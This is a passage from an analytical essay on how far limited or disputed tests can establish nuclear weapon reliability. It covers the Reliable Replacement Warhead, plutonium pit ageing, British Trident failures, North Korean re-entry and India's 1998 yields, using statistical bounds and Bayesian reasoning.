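"Close enough" was the weak point, because the laboratories had no accepted way to measure closeness. The W52 with a different explosive might have looked very close to the original, yet its yield collapsed. The reviewers sensibly proposed checking any measure of closeness against past surprises, since one that rated the altered W52 as safely close to its parent would be useless.

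The reviewers also criticised Livermore's plan to certify its design with a small set of non-nuclear experiments. The schedule assumed that the experiments would succeed and left little time to deal with a surprise. They suggested an experiment that the designers expected to fail in a particular way. A failure that matched the prediction would be better evidence for the simulations than another success.

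JASON had reviewed the programme for Congress in 2007. Arms Control Today quotes its summary: "certification is not yet assured". The Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work* reported remaining doubts about both the warhead's manufacture and its performance. NNSA announced that JASON had found NNSA's approach could lead to certification without a test, provided it added more technical work, experiments and outside review. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog by arms control specialists, mocked this reply. JASON's summary and NNSA's announcement are compatible, because JASON had said that the laboratories had not yet made the case for the warhead, not that it would fail.

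### Why Congress stopped the money

RRW's budget had risen from $9 million to almost $36 million in two years, and for fiscal year 2008 NNSA asked for nearly $89 million. Congress gave it nothing, and when the spending law passed in December 2007, NNSA told the laboratories to stop technical work on the design. Congress also refused a smaller request the next year. Lewis, in *After the Reliable Replacement Warhead*, called the programme "effectively dead", and the Obama administration cancelled it in 2009.

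Congress ended the funding partly because of JASON's findings. The same law required NNSA to start a programme called Advanced Certification, because JASON had found serious gaps in how the laboratories certified weapons. Hobson had supported RRW on a condition. In 2006 he wrote to the energy secretary that RRW was "a deal with Congress" and that the department had to shrink and consolidate its weapons factories in return. His Democratic successor, Peter Visclosky, complained that he saw far more enthusiasm for the warhead than for the shrinking. Congressional committees also wanted the government to explain how the warhead fitted its nuclear strategy, its non-proliferation policy and the future size of the stockpile.

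The programme had also lost much of its urgency in November 2006, when the laboratories published new estimates of how long plutonium lasts.

### How long plutonium lasts

The pit is the plutonium core of a warhead's first stage. The plutonium's radioactive decay knocks atoms out of place and leaves other elements in the metal. Nobody had observed very old pits, because the first ones date from the 1940s and Cold War planners expected to replace a warhead after 15 or 20 years. NNSA at first estimated that pits would last at least 45 to 60 years. Most pits in service date from the 1980s, so if that estimate had been right, many would need replacing between the 2020s and the 2040s.

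To see further ahead, scientists sped up plutonium's ageing by mixing in a form of the metal that decays much faster. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, damage built up 16 times as fast, so four years produced about 64 years' worth. But plutonium partly repairs itself as displaced atoms settle back, and the samples had only four years to repair themselves. The researchers kept them at various temperatures to match the repair to the damage, and compared them with naturally old metal.

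The laboratories also searched the records of past nuclear tests that had used pits of different ages, and ran computer simulations. In *Pit Lifetime*, JASON's review of this work, Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007) found no sign in the test records of ageing that would harm a warhead within a century. They put the minimum lifetime of most pit types above 100 years and said the laboratories had clear remedies for the rest. The laboratories had estimated at least 85 years for most pits (NNSA).

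Only scientists' knowledge of the pits had changed. JASON defined a pit's lifetime as the time until its margin shrinks to the size of the uncertainty. This usually happens before the weapon would fail. Suppose the generator's starter loses 1 revolution per minute (rpm) of speed each year, and the initial uncertainty is 50 rpm, as before. The table shows the starter's lifetime in years if engineers know the rate of loss exactly, and if they know it only to within 1 rpm per year either way.

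| Starting margin | Rate known exactly | Rate uncertain, worst cases added | Rate uncertain, errors combined as squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 80 | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| 200 | 150 | 75 | 94 |

Uncertainty about the rate halves the lifetime in the cautious calculation, so research alone can lengthen that estimate. The estimate also depends on the method, especially for warheads with small starting margins, as JASON noted.

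The new estimates supported the critics. Nelson had written earlier in 2006 that pits would probably last more than 90 years, and Richard Garwin argued that time and better computers had increased confidence in the old warheads. Those warheads could be refurbished for decades with the existing pits, while the new missile warhead would need new ones from the start. NNSA answered that explosives and other materials age too and that inspectors might discover defects. In 2008 the secretaries of defense and energy accepted that pits would last at least 85 to 100 years but said that ageing still added uncertainty, according to Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*.

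Later evidence was less favourable to the critics. After 2010 scientists began to measure some effects of ageing. In a 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress, JASON said that it saw no impending problem, but that the laboratories had neglected research on ageing for a decade and that their simulations might be unreliable for very old pits. It urged the government to start making pits again "as expeditiously as possible", because even in the best case some existing pits would be 80 years old before the factories could replace them. The United States had had no large pit factory since the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado closed in 1989.

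### The rush for new pits

The latest assessment, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), found that the plutonium is ageing slowly, with gradual changes that "do not call into question present weapons performance". JASON gave no new lifetime in years but expected updated figures for each warhead by fiscal year 2030. It still advised NNSA to establish the ability to make pits, which "may be needed" if ageing later causes trouble. NNSA at first withheld even the unclassified summary, then released it in August 2026 (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026, *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production*).

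By then NNSA was trying to speed up pit production at Los Alamos and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where new plants are expected to cost more than $30 billion (Fretwell, 2026, *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans*). In October 2026 Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argued that the agency was rushing without an integrated cost estimate or schedule and at the expense of safety. The pits in service were only about 37 to 48 years old. They argued that JASON's study did not justify making the officially required 80 pits a year, much less the 205 that some plans would allow. They also argued that being able to make pits did not oblige the country to put them in new designs.

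Scheber (2025) argued the opposite in *A Responsive Nuclear Warhead Infrastructure*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy. He wanted both sites to move faster and plan for larger output, so that the country could respond to technical faults or new threats from rivals.

Much of this dispute is about how long pits last. Suppose the plants reach full output in 2035 and replace the pits in 3,700 warheads, roughly the size of the American stockpile, starting with the oldest. At 80 a year they would finish in about 2081, when the last old pits would be 92 years old. At 205 a year they would finish in about 2053, when the last would be 64. So 80 a year is enough to replace every pit in time if pits last a century, but even 205 a year would be slightly too slow if they last only 60 years.

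On present evidence, ageing is therefore no reason to make 205 a year, though it supports having a working factory, because a plant takes many years to build and the 2030 assessment could find worse ageing than expected. The case for the higher rate must rest on Scheber's other argument, about rivals, or on a wish for new warheads.

### Designs that differ in detail

Miller wrote in November 2025 that the programme was just beginning to consider designs with about the same size, weight and yield as existing weapons that were physically new in some details. He considers them certifiable because they stay within a "well-tested 'design space'", the range of designs that past nuclear tests covered, provided that changes have a firm basis in the test records and leave enough margin. He adds that designers can raise margins without adding nuclear material, which counters Nelson's fear that a more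 dependable warhead would be less safe in an accident.

Miller does not name the warheads, but the description best fits the W87-1 and the W93. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) lists three warheads whose first production units have not yet been built. The W80-4 is a refurbished cruise-missile warhead, so it counts as a repair. The W87-1, for the Sentinel missile, adapts a tested design and will have newly made pits. The W93, for the Navy's Trident, is the newest of the three, and NNSA says it will draw on deployed or previously tested designs and need no nuclear test.

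Much of the case for RRW applies to the W93, and so do the old objections. Coghlan (2026) claims in *Nuclear Watchdog Sues for Plutonium Pit Production "Special Study"* that all future pits are for new designs, which would either weaken confidence in the stockpile or push the country back to testing. Whether either happens depends on how close the new designs are to tested ones, which outsiders cannot check because the designs are secret.

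The number of experiments the laboratories do can be checked. The National Academies said more experiments without nuclear explosions were essential to certifying a new warhead. Scheber, who supports the W93, complains that the laboratories rely too heavily on simulation. One experienced designer told him for his 2015 study that stewardship needed about twelve large non-nuclear implosion experiments a year. In 2023, the main Los Alamos facility for these experiments carried out four.

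## Britain's Trident: judging reliability from very few launches

The argument over the Reliable Replacement Warhead was about how far tests of one weapon count as evidence about a similar one. Britain faces the same question about its missiles. Its nuclear force consists of four Vanguard-class submarines that carry the Trident II D5, an American missile that the US Navy also uses. The Royal Navy has fired only twelve since 1994, and the last two launches, in June 2016 and January 2024, failed. The US Navy fires several a year, and they rarely fail.

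### How the two failures came out

The Royal Navy holds a demonstration and shakedown operation when a new submarine enters service or an old one finishes a long overhaul. The crew fires an unarmed missile off Florida while a joint British and American team assesses them. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence* reproduces the ministry's list of the eleven launches up to 2016. Lockheed Martin (2012), which makes the missile, counted the first ten as successes.

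| Submarine | Missile succeeded | Missile failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HMS Vanguard | 1994 (twice), 2005 | 2024 |
| HMS Victorious | 1995 (twice), 2009 | |
| HMS Vigilant | 1997 (twice), 2012 | |
| HMS Vengeance | 2000 | 2016 |

HMS Vengeance test-fired a Trident missile on 20 June 2016, three days before the referendum on leaving the European Union. Governments had usually publicised such tests with film of the missile, but this time ministers said nothing. In January 2017 the *Sunday Times* reported that the missile had veered towards the United States instead of heading for Africa. According to the BBC, Theresa May had learned of the test on becoming prime minister in July, shortly before MPs voted to renew Trident.

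The defence secretary, Michael Fallon, refused to give the Commons "operational details" but said he had "absolute confidence" in the system. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the media* (2017) quoted a government spokesperson who called the missile's effectiveness "unquestionable". Fallon declined to appear before the Defence Committee, which instead took evidence from Lord West, a former head of the navy, and the defence academic Michael Clarke. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), Clarke cited American press reports that controllers had diverted the missile into the ocean to destroy it. West thought secrecy was pointless because Russia gets advance warning of every launch and watches it. UK Parliament's *Trident testing* (2017), a motion signed by 32 members, contrasted this secrecy with the details a minister had given after the successful launch of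 2012.

The second failure became public about three weeks after it happened. HMS Vanguard fired the missile on 30 January 2024 with the defence secretary, Grant Shapps, and the head of the navy aboard. *The Sun* reported that compressed gas pushed the missile out of its tube but the first-stage motor did not work properly. The newspaper said the missile fell into the sea yards from the submarine instead of flying 6,000 kilometres (cited in Breaking Defense, *UK admits Trident nuclear missile anomaly caused test misfire*, 2024).

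Shapps told Parliament that an "anomaly" had occurred. He called it "event specific", with no implications for the wider Trident system, and again declared "absolute confidence" (Joint Forces News, *Statement on HMS Vanguard Demonstration and Shakedown*). John Healey, for the opposition, called the reports concerning and asked for reassurance (ITV News, *Assurances demanded after 'concerning' reports about Trident missile misfire*, 2024). David Cullen, who runs a group that monitors British nuclear weapons, told CBS News that the weapons programme "is not functioning", but one failed launch can't support so broad a claim.

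No later British launch is publicly known. The campaign group Nukewatch UK reports in *Royal Navy Vanguard class nuclear armed submarine movements* (2026) that three of the four submarines were at sea at once in October 2026, which is rare. It thought the most likely reason was an exercise, and the next most likely was a trip to the American base at Kings Bay, Georgia, to load missiles and perhaps fire one.

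### Twelve launches

Ten successes in twelve launches is a success rate of 83 percent. The zero-failure rule does not cover a record with failures, but the same reasoning does. The lower bound is the reliability R at which a record this good or better, with at most two failures, would have only a 5 percent chance:

R¹² + 12R¹¹(1 − R) + 66R¹⁰(1 − R)² = 0.05, which gives R ≈ 0.56.

The three terms are the chances of no failure, of one failure (which could be any of the 12 launches) and of two (which could be any of 66 pairs). The reverse calculation gives an upper bound of 0.97, because if R were higher, the chance of two or more failures would be less than 5 percent. The British launches alone are therefore compatible with failure rates from about one in thirty to almost one in two.

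After the 2012 launch, with ten successes in ten launches, the lower bound on reliability was 0.74. It fell to 0.64 after the 2016 failure and to 0.56 after the 2024 failure. West said Britain fires about one missile every four years. At that rate, four more successes in a row would take about sixteen years and raise the bound only to 0.66.

The ministry uses a different standard. Its list notes that the submarine was certified to return to service after every launch, and Shapps reported the same for Vanguard in 2024. By that standard the record is twelve out of twelve, which supports a lower bound of 0.78 on the steps up to the missile leaving the tube. This is a fair way to judge a crew, whose job is to launch the missile properly, but it doesn't measure the chance that a warhead would reach its target. Lucas (2017) objected in a parliamentary motion, *Trident Missile Test*, that Vengeance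 had gone back on patrol without a successful missile firing for 16 years.

### Adding the American flights

*Successful Trident II D5 Life Extension (D5LE) Launches Demonstrate Continued Readiness* (Crew-Kelly, 2025) reports that the US Navy fired four more missiles in September 2025 and counted 197 successful flights in total. Seapower's *LM Advances Trident II D5 Modernization with $850M Award* (2026) still gave the total as 197 in July 2026. This total appears to include the ten British successes, because Lockheed Martin (2009) counted a launch by HMS Victorious as the 127th in the series. Adding ten to 197 would count them twice.

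The Navy's figure leaves out failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it alone. UK Defence Journal's *U.S. launches multiple Trident nuclear missiles in test* called the 197 flights "consecutive", but the Navy had not used that word, and the two British failures rule it out. Clarke told the Defence Committee that one flight in 162 had failed since 1989, after five failures earlier in development. The 2024 failure brings the total since 1989 to two, provided no American flight has failed since he spoke. Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, gave only a "single figure" for failures since 1989 in the institute's *What went wrong with the Trident missile test launch, in one graphic* (2024). The true number is therefore probably between two and nine.

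| Record | Launches | Success rate | Range of reliability (95% bound at each end) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British launches only | 12 | 83.3% | 56.2% to 97.0% |
| Both navies, two failures in all | 199 | 99.0% | 96.9% to 99.8% |
| Both navies, nine failures in all | 206 | 95.6% | 92.5% to 97.7% |

Pooling the British and American records raises the lower bound on reliability from 56 percent to more than 92 percent, whatever the number of American failures. Almost all the reassurance comes from the American flights, so it depends on whether they test the same thing as the British ones.

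The British and American records look different, but how surprising the difference is depends on how many American flights have failed since 1989. If none has, both failures in 199 launches fell among the 12 British ones, which would happen by luck about once in 300 times. If seven have, two or more of the nine failures would fall among the British launches by luck about once in 11 times, which is not very surprising. The US Navy could easily settle the question by stating the missing number.

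### What the two navies share

The case for pooling British and American test records starts with the missiles, which Britain draws from a stock it shares with the US Navy. West told the committee that there is "absolutely no difference" between the two countries' missiles. *Should We Worry About The Trident 'Failure'?* (2024), a post on the commentary blog Thin Pinstriped Line, adds that the missile compartment of a Vanguard-class submarine is a scaled-down American one and that British crews follow American launch procedures. It concludes that there is no need to worry. Clarke said that Britain relies on American tests for confidence in the missile and uses its own launches mainly to test the submarines.

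But Britain builds its own submarines, trains their crews and supplies the warheads. American test flights, however many there are, provide no evidence about whether a British warhead would explode.

Maintenance differs too. Vanguard's overhaul ran from December 2015 to July 2022, and the submarine left the dockyard only in May 2023, according to Armada International. With one submarine in long refit and the others slow to repair, patrols have lengthened to six months or more. Euronews' *217-day underwater patrol of UK's nuclear submarine HMS Vengeance worries experts* (2026) reported one of the longest in November. Missiles on such patrols go far longer between inspections ashore, and American flights show the effect only if American missiles have been on similarly long patrols.

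Even the missiles the two navies use may no longer be identical. The US Navy finished a programme to extend the missile's life in 2017 and fired the refreshed version in 2025. Nukewatch UK notes that the Royal Navy has published no timetable for adopting that version and may lag behind. If so, recent American successes are weaker evidence for the reliability of the missiles on British patrols than the total of 197 suggests.

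A fault peculiar to Britain would also do more damage than a random failure, because Britain normally has only one submarine on patrol. If that submarine's maintenance disabled its missiles, the whole force available at the time would fail together.

### Updating a belief with twelve launches

The imagined sceptic of Polaris used Bayesian updating after the missile's one live success, multiplying the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how probable the evidence is under each.

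Suppose British launches are either as reliable as American ones, at 0.98, or only 0.80 reliable because of something in British handling. Exactly two failures in twelve launches would have a 2.2 percent chance in the first case and a 28 percent chance in the second, making that result about 13 times as likely if there is a British problem. An analyst who initially gave the British problem a 5 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, should now give it odds of 13 to 19, or about 41 percent.

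The result depends more on the American figure than on the assumed British reliability of 0.80. That assumption is close to the observed rate of 83 percent, which favours the explanation of a British problem, but replacing it with 0.90 lowers the ratio only to 11. If the missile's ordinary reliability is 0.95, as nine failures in 206 launches would suggest, the ratio falls to about 3 and the chance of a British problem rises only from 5 percent to 13 percent.

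The same rule can combine the British and American records without treating them as identical. Each American flight counts as some fraction of a British launch, and the tally starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a common way of representing almost no prior knowledge. The estimated chance that the next British missile works is the number of successes in the tally divided by the total.

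| Weight of one American flight | Next British launch works, if no American flight failed | If seven American flights failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ignore them) | 79% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 94% |
| 1 (same system) | 99% | 95% |

There are so many American flights that counting each as a tenth of a British one still moves the estimate most of the way to the American success rate. The reported details of the British failures make it hard to argue that the American flights are largely irrelevant. Both missiles left the submarine before failing, and West called a fault in the missile "an American issue". A weight near 1 seems reasonable for the flight of the missile, and a much lower one for anything that British upkeep can affect.

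### Explaining a failure away

A fault in the missile itself counts against the stock that the US and British navies share, while a fault caused by British handling counts against Britain's force. A failure can be excluded from both records only if the test itself caused it. The War Zone's *Royal Navy Trident Ballistic Missile Fails Test Launch* took the phrase "event specific" in this sense, to imply that the fault would not have happened in war.

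The explanation is possible because Lockheed Martin's kit for converting a missile for testing adds range safety devices, tracking systems and telemetry instruments, which radio measurements to the ground. A missile on patrol carries none of these. West suspected that the controllers in 2016 had received inconsistent readings and ditched the missile as a precaution, and he agreed that it might have been working perfectly. If that is what happened, the flight is not evidence against the missile's reliability.

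Clarke also spoke of a telemetry failure, but when a member asked what telemetry was, he said it was essentially inertial navigation, the system that steers the missile. He thought some sort of guidance failure was reasonably certain. A guidance failure would send an armed missile off course just as it did the test missile, whereas the fault the other witness called a telemetry failure would be harmless in war. The government has never said publicly which fault occurred.

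"Event specific" could also mean that one missile had a defect that no other missile shared. Such a failure should still count, because a reliability of 95 percent means that about one missile in twenty has a fault of its own, and a tester who excludes these cases will find every missile reliable. Excluding only some failures also inflates the estimate. If a missile works 80 percent of the time and officials blame half of all failures on the test, they will record 80 successes for every 10 failures, a rate of 89 percent.

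Excluding a failure is justified when investigators can name the part that failed, show that it exists only in test missiles, and reproduce the fault on the ground. The abandoned Minuteman launch of 19 October 1966 nearly met this standard, since the failed part was there only for the test. It also helps to list the excludable faults before the launch, since afterwards everyone has a reason to find one. An excluded launch is removed from the count rather than counted as a success. If Britain could show that the 2024 fault was in the test kit, its record would be ten successes in eleven launches, with a lower bound of 0.64. Excluding both failures would restore the record of ten out of ten and the bound of 0.74.

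Ministers' assurances are weak evidence that these conditions hold. West told the committee that if the missile had a fundamental flaw, the government would have to think very differently about what to disclose. If a government would sound confident whether the fault was trivial or serious, its confidence should hardly change anyone's estimate of the odds. Officials may know much more, because the American range collects the flight data and both countries analyse them. Outsiders do not know whether the two failures are related, as Savill acknowledged in RUSI's *Warship breakdowns and nuclear missile failures* (2024).

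Later flights offer better evidence. The American total rose from 191 in February 2024 to 197 in September 2025. If no flight failed in between and the missiles came from the same stock, six successes make it unlikely that more than about 40 percent of that stock had a fault that would stop a missile. But six flights would more often than not miss a fault present in one missile in ten. Clarke, who had long argued that Britain should test more often, said cost was one reason it did not.

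## North Korea and India: judging weapons from separate or disputed tests

Britain can judge its Trident missiles by almost 200 American launches as well as its own twelve. North Korea and India have no partner's test record to draw on, and both have tested far less than the United States. North Korea exploded six nuclear devices underground between 2006 and 2017 and has flown missiles powerful enough to cross the Pacific, but nobody has seen it explode a nuclear warhead carried by a missile. India exploded what it called a hydrogen bomb in 1998, but a scientist who helped run the test later said the bomb had failed.

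### What a steep flight measures

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) on a normal path from North Korea would usually have to cross Japan before it fell into the Pacific. North Korea instead fires its ICBMs almost straight up, so they come down in the sea between Korea and Japan. According to Shephard Media's *North Korea launches first ICBM since 2017*, a missile launched in March 2022 climbed 6,248.5 kilometres, landed only 1,090 kilometres away and flew for 71 minutes.

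The height shows how fast the missile was going when its engines stopped, and the same speed on a flatter path would carry it much farther. If one ignores the air, the Earth's rotation and the distance covered while the engines burn, a missile that can rise straight up to height h has a maximum range of

range = 2R × arcsin(h / R),

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and the angle is in radians. For the 2022 flight the formula gives about 17,500 kilometres, more than enough to reach any part of the continental United States. In October 2024 a new missile, the Hwasong-19, climbed about 7,700 kilometres by North Korea's account, and Janes, a defence publisher, found that South Korean and Japanese measurements broadly agreed. That is higher than the Earth's radius, so by this reasoning the missile could reach any point on the globe.

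The formula is rough and tends to understate the range, partly because a steep climb wastes more thrust against gravity. A larger difficulty is that observers can measure how high a missile goes but not how much its payload weighs, and a missile flies farther with a light dummy than with a real warhead. In August 2017 Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two German rocket engineers argued on these grounds that the missile North Korea had flown that July could not carry a nuclear warhead to the continental United States.

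A steep flight shows less about re-entry, because the re-entry vehicle hits the atmosphere at about the same speed as on a normal path but at a different angle. Coming almost straight down, it slows abruptly and heats up very fast, but only briefly. On a normal path it might come in at about 23 degrees to the horizontal, which makes its route through the lowest 100 kilometres of air about two and a half times as long. The peak stress is lower, but heat has more time to reach the warhead, and winds have more time to push the vehicle off course. A vehicle could therefore survive a steep flight and fail on a normal one, or break up on a steep flight and survive a normal one.

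North Korea may not even have good data from its own flights. A radio receiver on the ground loses the signal from an object 1,000 kilometres away once the object drops below about 78 kilometres, because the Earth's curve blocks it. The worst heating happens lower than that. Unless North Korea had a ship or an aircraft near the landing point, it would have lost the signal just as the re-entry test began. American and Japanese sensors were better placed to observe it.

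### The disagreement of 2017

The Hwasong-14, the missile that Postol doubted, made its second flight on 28 July 2017. According to a report in *The Diplomat*, quoted in TWZ's *ICBM Reentry Vehicle Capability Still Unproven By North Korea, U.S. Military Says*, the CIA concluded that the flight had not demonstrated successful re-entry. But the agency also judged that the re-entry vehicles would probably work on a normal path to the United States.

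Other experts were more doubtful. Michael Elleman, a missile engineer at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, studied video from a television camera in northern Japan and thought it showed the vehicle breaking up a few kilometres above the sea. South Korea's vice defence minister, Suh Choo-suk, said in August that North Korea had not fully mastered re-entry and needed at least another year or two.

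The two governments could agree about what happened on 28 July and still disagree about whether the vehicle would survive a normal flight. The CIA's conclusion makes sense if the vehicle broke under a peak load that a normal path would not impose, but not if the heat shield was too thin, because a normal path would heat the shield for longer. No North Korean ICBM had flown a normal path, so the CIA had to rely on calculation, as American engineers did for routes over the Arctic. The governments also applied different standards, since "would probably work" requires much less than "mastered". An agency warning a president about a possible attack has reason to use the lower standard.

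North Korea could have settled much of the doubt about its weapons by firing a missile with a live nuclear warhead. It exploded its largest device on 3 September 2017, and later that month its foreign minister suggested that it might test a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific. The physicist James Acton had already told NPR that a live missile test would be the ultimate way for North Korea to prove its capabilities. Any such test would be dangerous, and the missile would also have had to fly over Japan.

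Arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis feared that North Korea would test a live nuclear warhead on a missile despite the risk, because China had. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, President Lyndon Johnson said that many years separated a first device from reliable weapons that could reach a target. In Lewis's telling, Americans dismissed the Chinese bomb because it could not go on a missile, and Washington took it far more seriously after China fired one on a missile in 1966. The historian Alex Wellerstein bet that North Korea would not do the same, since it had less risky ways to show what it could do, and he has been right so far. The parallel was always loose, because China also had military reasons for the 1966 test and could fire over its own desert.

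### What changed by the end of 2026

North Korea stopped testing ICBMs after November 2017 and resumed in 2022. It came closest to a normal-path test that October, when a shorter-range missile crossed Japan and flew about 4,600 kilometres. The missile's reentry vehicle came in more slowly than an ICBM's would, so its survival is only partial evidence that an ICBM's would survive. North Korea continued to fly its ICBMs on steep paths. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 ICBM flew three times in 2023 without a known failure, which by the zero-failure rule supports a lower bound of 0.37 on the reliability of launch and boost. The Hwasong-19 has one known flight, which supports a lower bound of 0.05.

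North Korea also wants to put several warheads on one missile. In June 2024 it announced a successful test of warhead separation, but South Korea's military said the missile had exploded in mid-air (Janes). 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, counts the test as a failure and expects the country would need at least several successful flights over a few years to develop a multiple-warhead missile (*A New Rocket Motor Further Muddles North Korea’s Solid-Propellant ICBM Outlook*, 2026).

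North Korea is not publicly known to have flown an ICBM since October 2024. It launched none in 2025, according to 38 North's *New Missiles But Fewer Launches, a Missile Sub Reveal* (2026), but it unveiled a new one, the Hwasong-20. Arms Control Today's *North and South Korea Invest in New Missiles* notes that North Korea had tested the engine but had not flown the missile. In November 2026 satellite images suggested another ground test of an engine, according to Zwirko's *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine* (2026). Each new model starts with no flight record, so frequent redesign makes reliability harder to prove.

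North Korea's most recent major launch, on 3 October 2026, was of a shorter-range missile that can manoeuvre. Panda (2026), in *How North Korea’s newest ‘hypersonic’ missile could foil adversary defenses*, ranks it as the country's most significant new strategic weapon since the Hwasong-20. Its range is disputed. State media gave 1,000 kilometres and South Korea's military more than 700, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Kim oversees hypersonic missile launch, calls for bolstering war deterrent* (2026). Kim Jong Un's sister said that South Korea and Japan had failed to track the missile. She may have been right, because a missile that changes course at low altitude is hard to track, but she had an obvious reason to say so whether or not it was true.

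The later flights have therefore largely settled the question of range, but re-entry remains about as uncertain as it was in 2017. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that North Korea had successfully tested missiles able to reach the whole continental United States. It estimated that the country had fewer than ten ICBMs and might have 50 by 2035 (The Korea Daily's *North Korea could possess 50 ICBMs by 2035, U.S. intelligence warns*). But in November 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, had said of a working re-entry vehicle, "We've not yet seen that capability." An American official told The Washington Times (2025) that North Korea itself was unlikely to have great confidence in its ICBMs and re-entry vehicles.

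### How large was India's explosion?

India exploded three devices together at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, on 11 May 1998. It said one was a 43-kiloton thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a second, fusion stage. The others were a 12-kiloton fission bomb and a much smaller device. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), which designed the devices, soon put the total at 58 kilotons, give or take 5.

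The seismologist Terry Wallace used records from 22 stations to put India's yield at no more than 15 kilotons, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*. A team writing in *Science* estimated 9 to 16 kilotons. Early outside estimates had been higher. American Institute of Physics (1998) gave 25 to 30 kilotons, and Physics World reported an American analysis of 30 to 60, consistent with India's claim.

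The estimates vary so much because a small change in the measured magnitude means a large change in yield. Seismologists use a rule of the form

magnitude = C + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons),

where C depends on the rock around the explosion. Sikka, Roy and colleagues (1998), in *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran*, set out BARC's case for two corrections. They argued that the shock waves from the two larger explosions, about a kilometre apart on an east-west line, partly cancelled each other except to the north and south. The worldwide average magnitude was therefore too low. They also argued that C was lower at Pokhran than at the Soviet test site which foreign analysts had used for comparison. The table shows the yield in kilotons for three magnitudes, with BARC's C and with one 0.3 higher, chosen for illustration.

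| Average magnitude | BARC's C (4.05) | C of 4.35 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0 (international data centre) | 18 | 7 |
| 5.2 (US Geological Survey) | 34 | 14 |
| 5.39 (BARC, corrected for direction) | 61 | 24 |

The corrections for rock and direction both raise the estimated yield, and India's figure depends on both. BARC had a good precedent for the rock correction, because American analysts once put some Soviet explosions at 300 to 500 kilotons when the real figure was near 150. Wallace found no pattern by direction in the records, and BARC replied that his data included very few stations to the north.

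The weakest part of BARC's case is that it set its value of C by the yield of India's first nuclear test, in 1974. It calculated that the 1998 explosions were 4.45 times as powerful as the 1974 one. If the 1974 yield was 13 kilotons, as India says, the 1998 total would be 58 kilotons. But Wallace put the 1974 yield below 5 kilotons, according to Frontline's *Yields called into question* (1998), and the 1998 total would then be at most 22 kilotons.

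None of this could show what kind of bomb India had exploded. Ray Kidder, the Livermore physicist from the 1987 dispute, pointed out that even a small explosion could have come from a thermonuclear device.

### Santhanam's challenge

The dispute resumed in August 2009, when K. Santhanam told a seminar in Delhi that the thermonuclear test had been a "fizzle". He had led the 1998 work for the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), which ran many of the instruments. He and Ashok Parthasarathi, a former government science adviser, wrote in *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (Santhanam, 2009) that the second stage had failed. They argued that a successful explosion would have destroyed the shaft and the steel frame over its mouth, but both were intact. They also wrote that the 25-kiloton fission bomb had left a crater 25 metres wide, while the supposed 50-kiloton bomb, which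 should have left one almost 70 metres wide, had left none.

Santhanam also said that the government settled the matter in late 1998, when the national security adviser called in both organisations and the heads of the armed forces. When the scientists could not agree, the adviser took a voice vote, although the officers had no expertise in yields, and then declared that the government would stand by R. Chidambaram, the head of the atomic energy programme. MacKenzie argued that an accuracy figure depends partly on agreement among experts, but if Santhanam's account is right, officials chose this yield figure because the experts disagreed.

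Chidambaram and his successor, Anil Kakodkar, replied at a press conference reported in The Hindu. They put the fission bomb's yield at 15 kilotons, not 25, and the thermonuclear bomb's at 45. They said that specialists from both organisations had found anomalies in DRDO's data and rejected them. The two bombs had been placed in different kinds of rock, and simulations that allowed for this reproduced the effects on the ground. Samples from the thermonuclear site also contained far more of certain radioactive isotopes, relative to fission products, than samples from the fission site, as expected if fusion had taken place.

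Both sides' arguments have weaknesses. Chidambaram said he could not see which scaling law Santhanam had used for the crater, and the objection was fair. If crater width grows with the cube root of yield, doubling the yield turns 25 metres into about 31, not 70. Santhanam also cited seismic opinion from around the world, yet his 25 kilotons for the fission bomb alone is more than Wallace's total for all the explosions that day. On Chidambaram's side, simulations that reproduce effects already observed are weak evidence. The isotopes suggest that some fusion fuel burned but do not show how much. A second stage that burned only in part would fit the isotopes and might also explain the undamaged shaft. P. K. Iyengar, a former head of the atomic energy programme, had argued in 2000 that the burn was partial.

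Publishing figures for the fusion yield might settle the question, but Chidambaram said that no nuclear state reveals its thermonuclear design. Both sides also had a stake in the dispute, since BARC was defending its own bomb and Santhanam was arguing that India should not rush to sign the test ban treaty.

Kakodkar claimed that the tests had given India the ability to build weapons of up to 200 kilotons, more than four times the official yield of the thermonuclear bomb it tested. Chidambaram added that better computers had made many tests unnecessary, as in the United States. But American laboratories check their simulations against data from more than 1,000 explosions, while India has only one thermonuclear test, and its result is disputed.

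The argument revived in late 2025, after President Trump's order on testing. South Asian Voices (2025) quotes the academic Happymon Jacob, who wants India to test a thermonuclear weapon if the United States resumes testing, but argues that the gain in credibility would be small. A test would also break the moratorium on which India's civil nuclear agreement with the United States depends (Mainstream Weekly).

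### Is an unproven arsenal enough to deter?

Santhanam thought a country whose thermonuclear test had failed could not claim a credible deterrent. American officials in 1998 cared less about the result. One told the *Los Angeles Times* that he would not argue with experts about the number of tests, because what mattered was that both India and Pakistan had tested.

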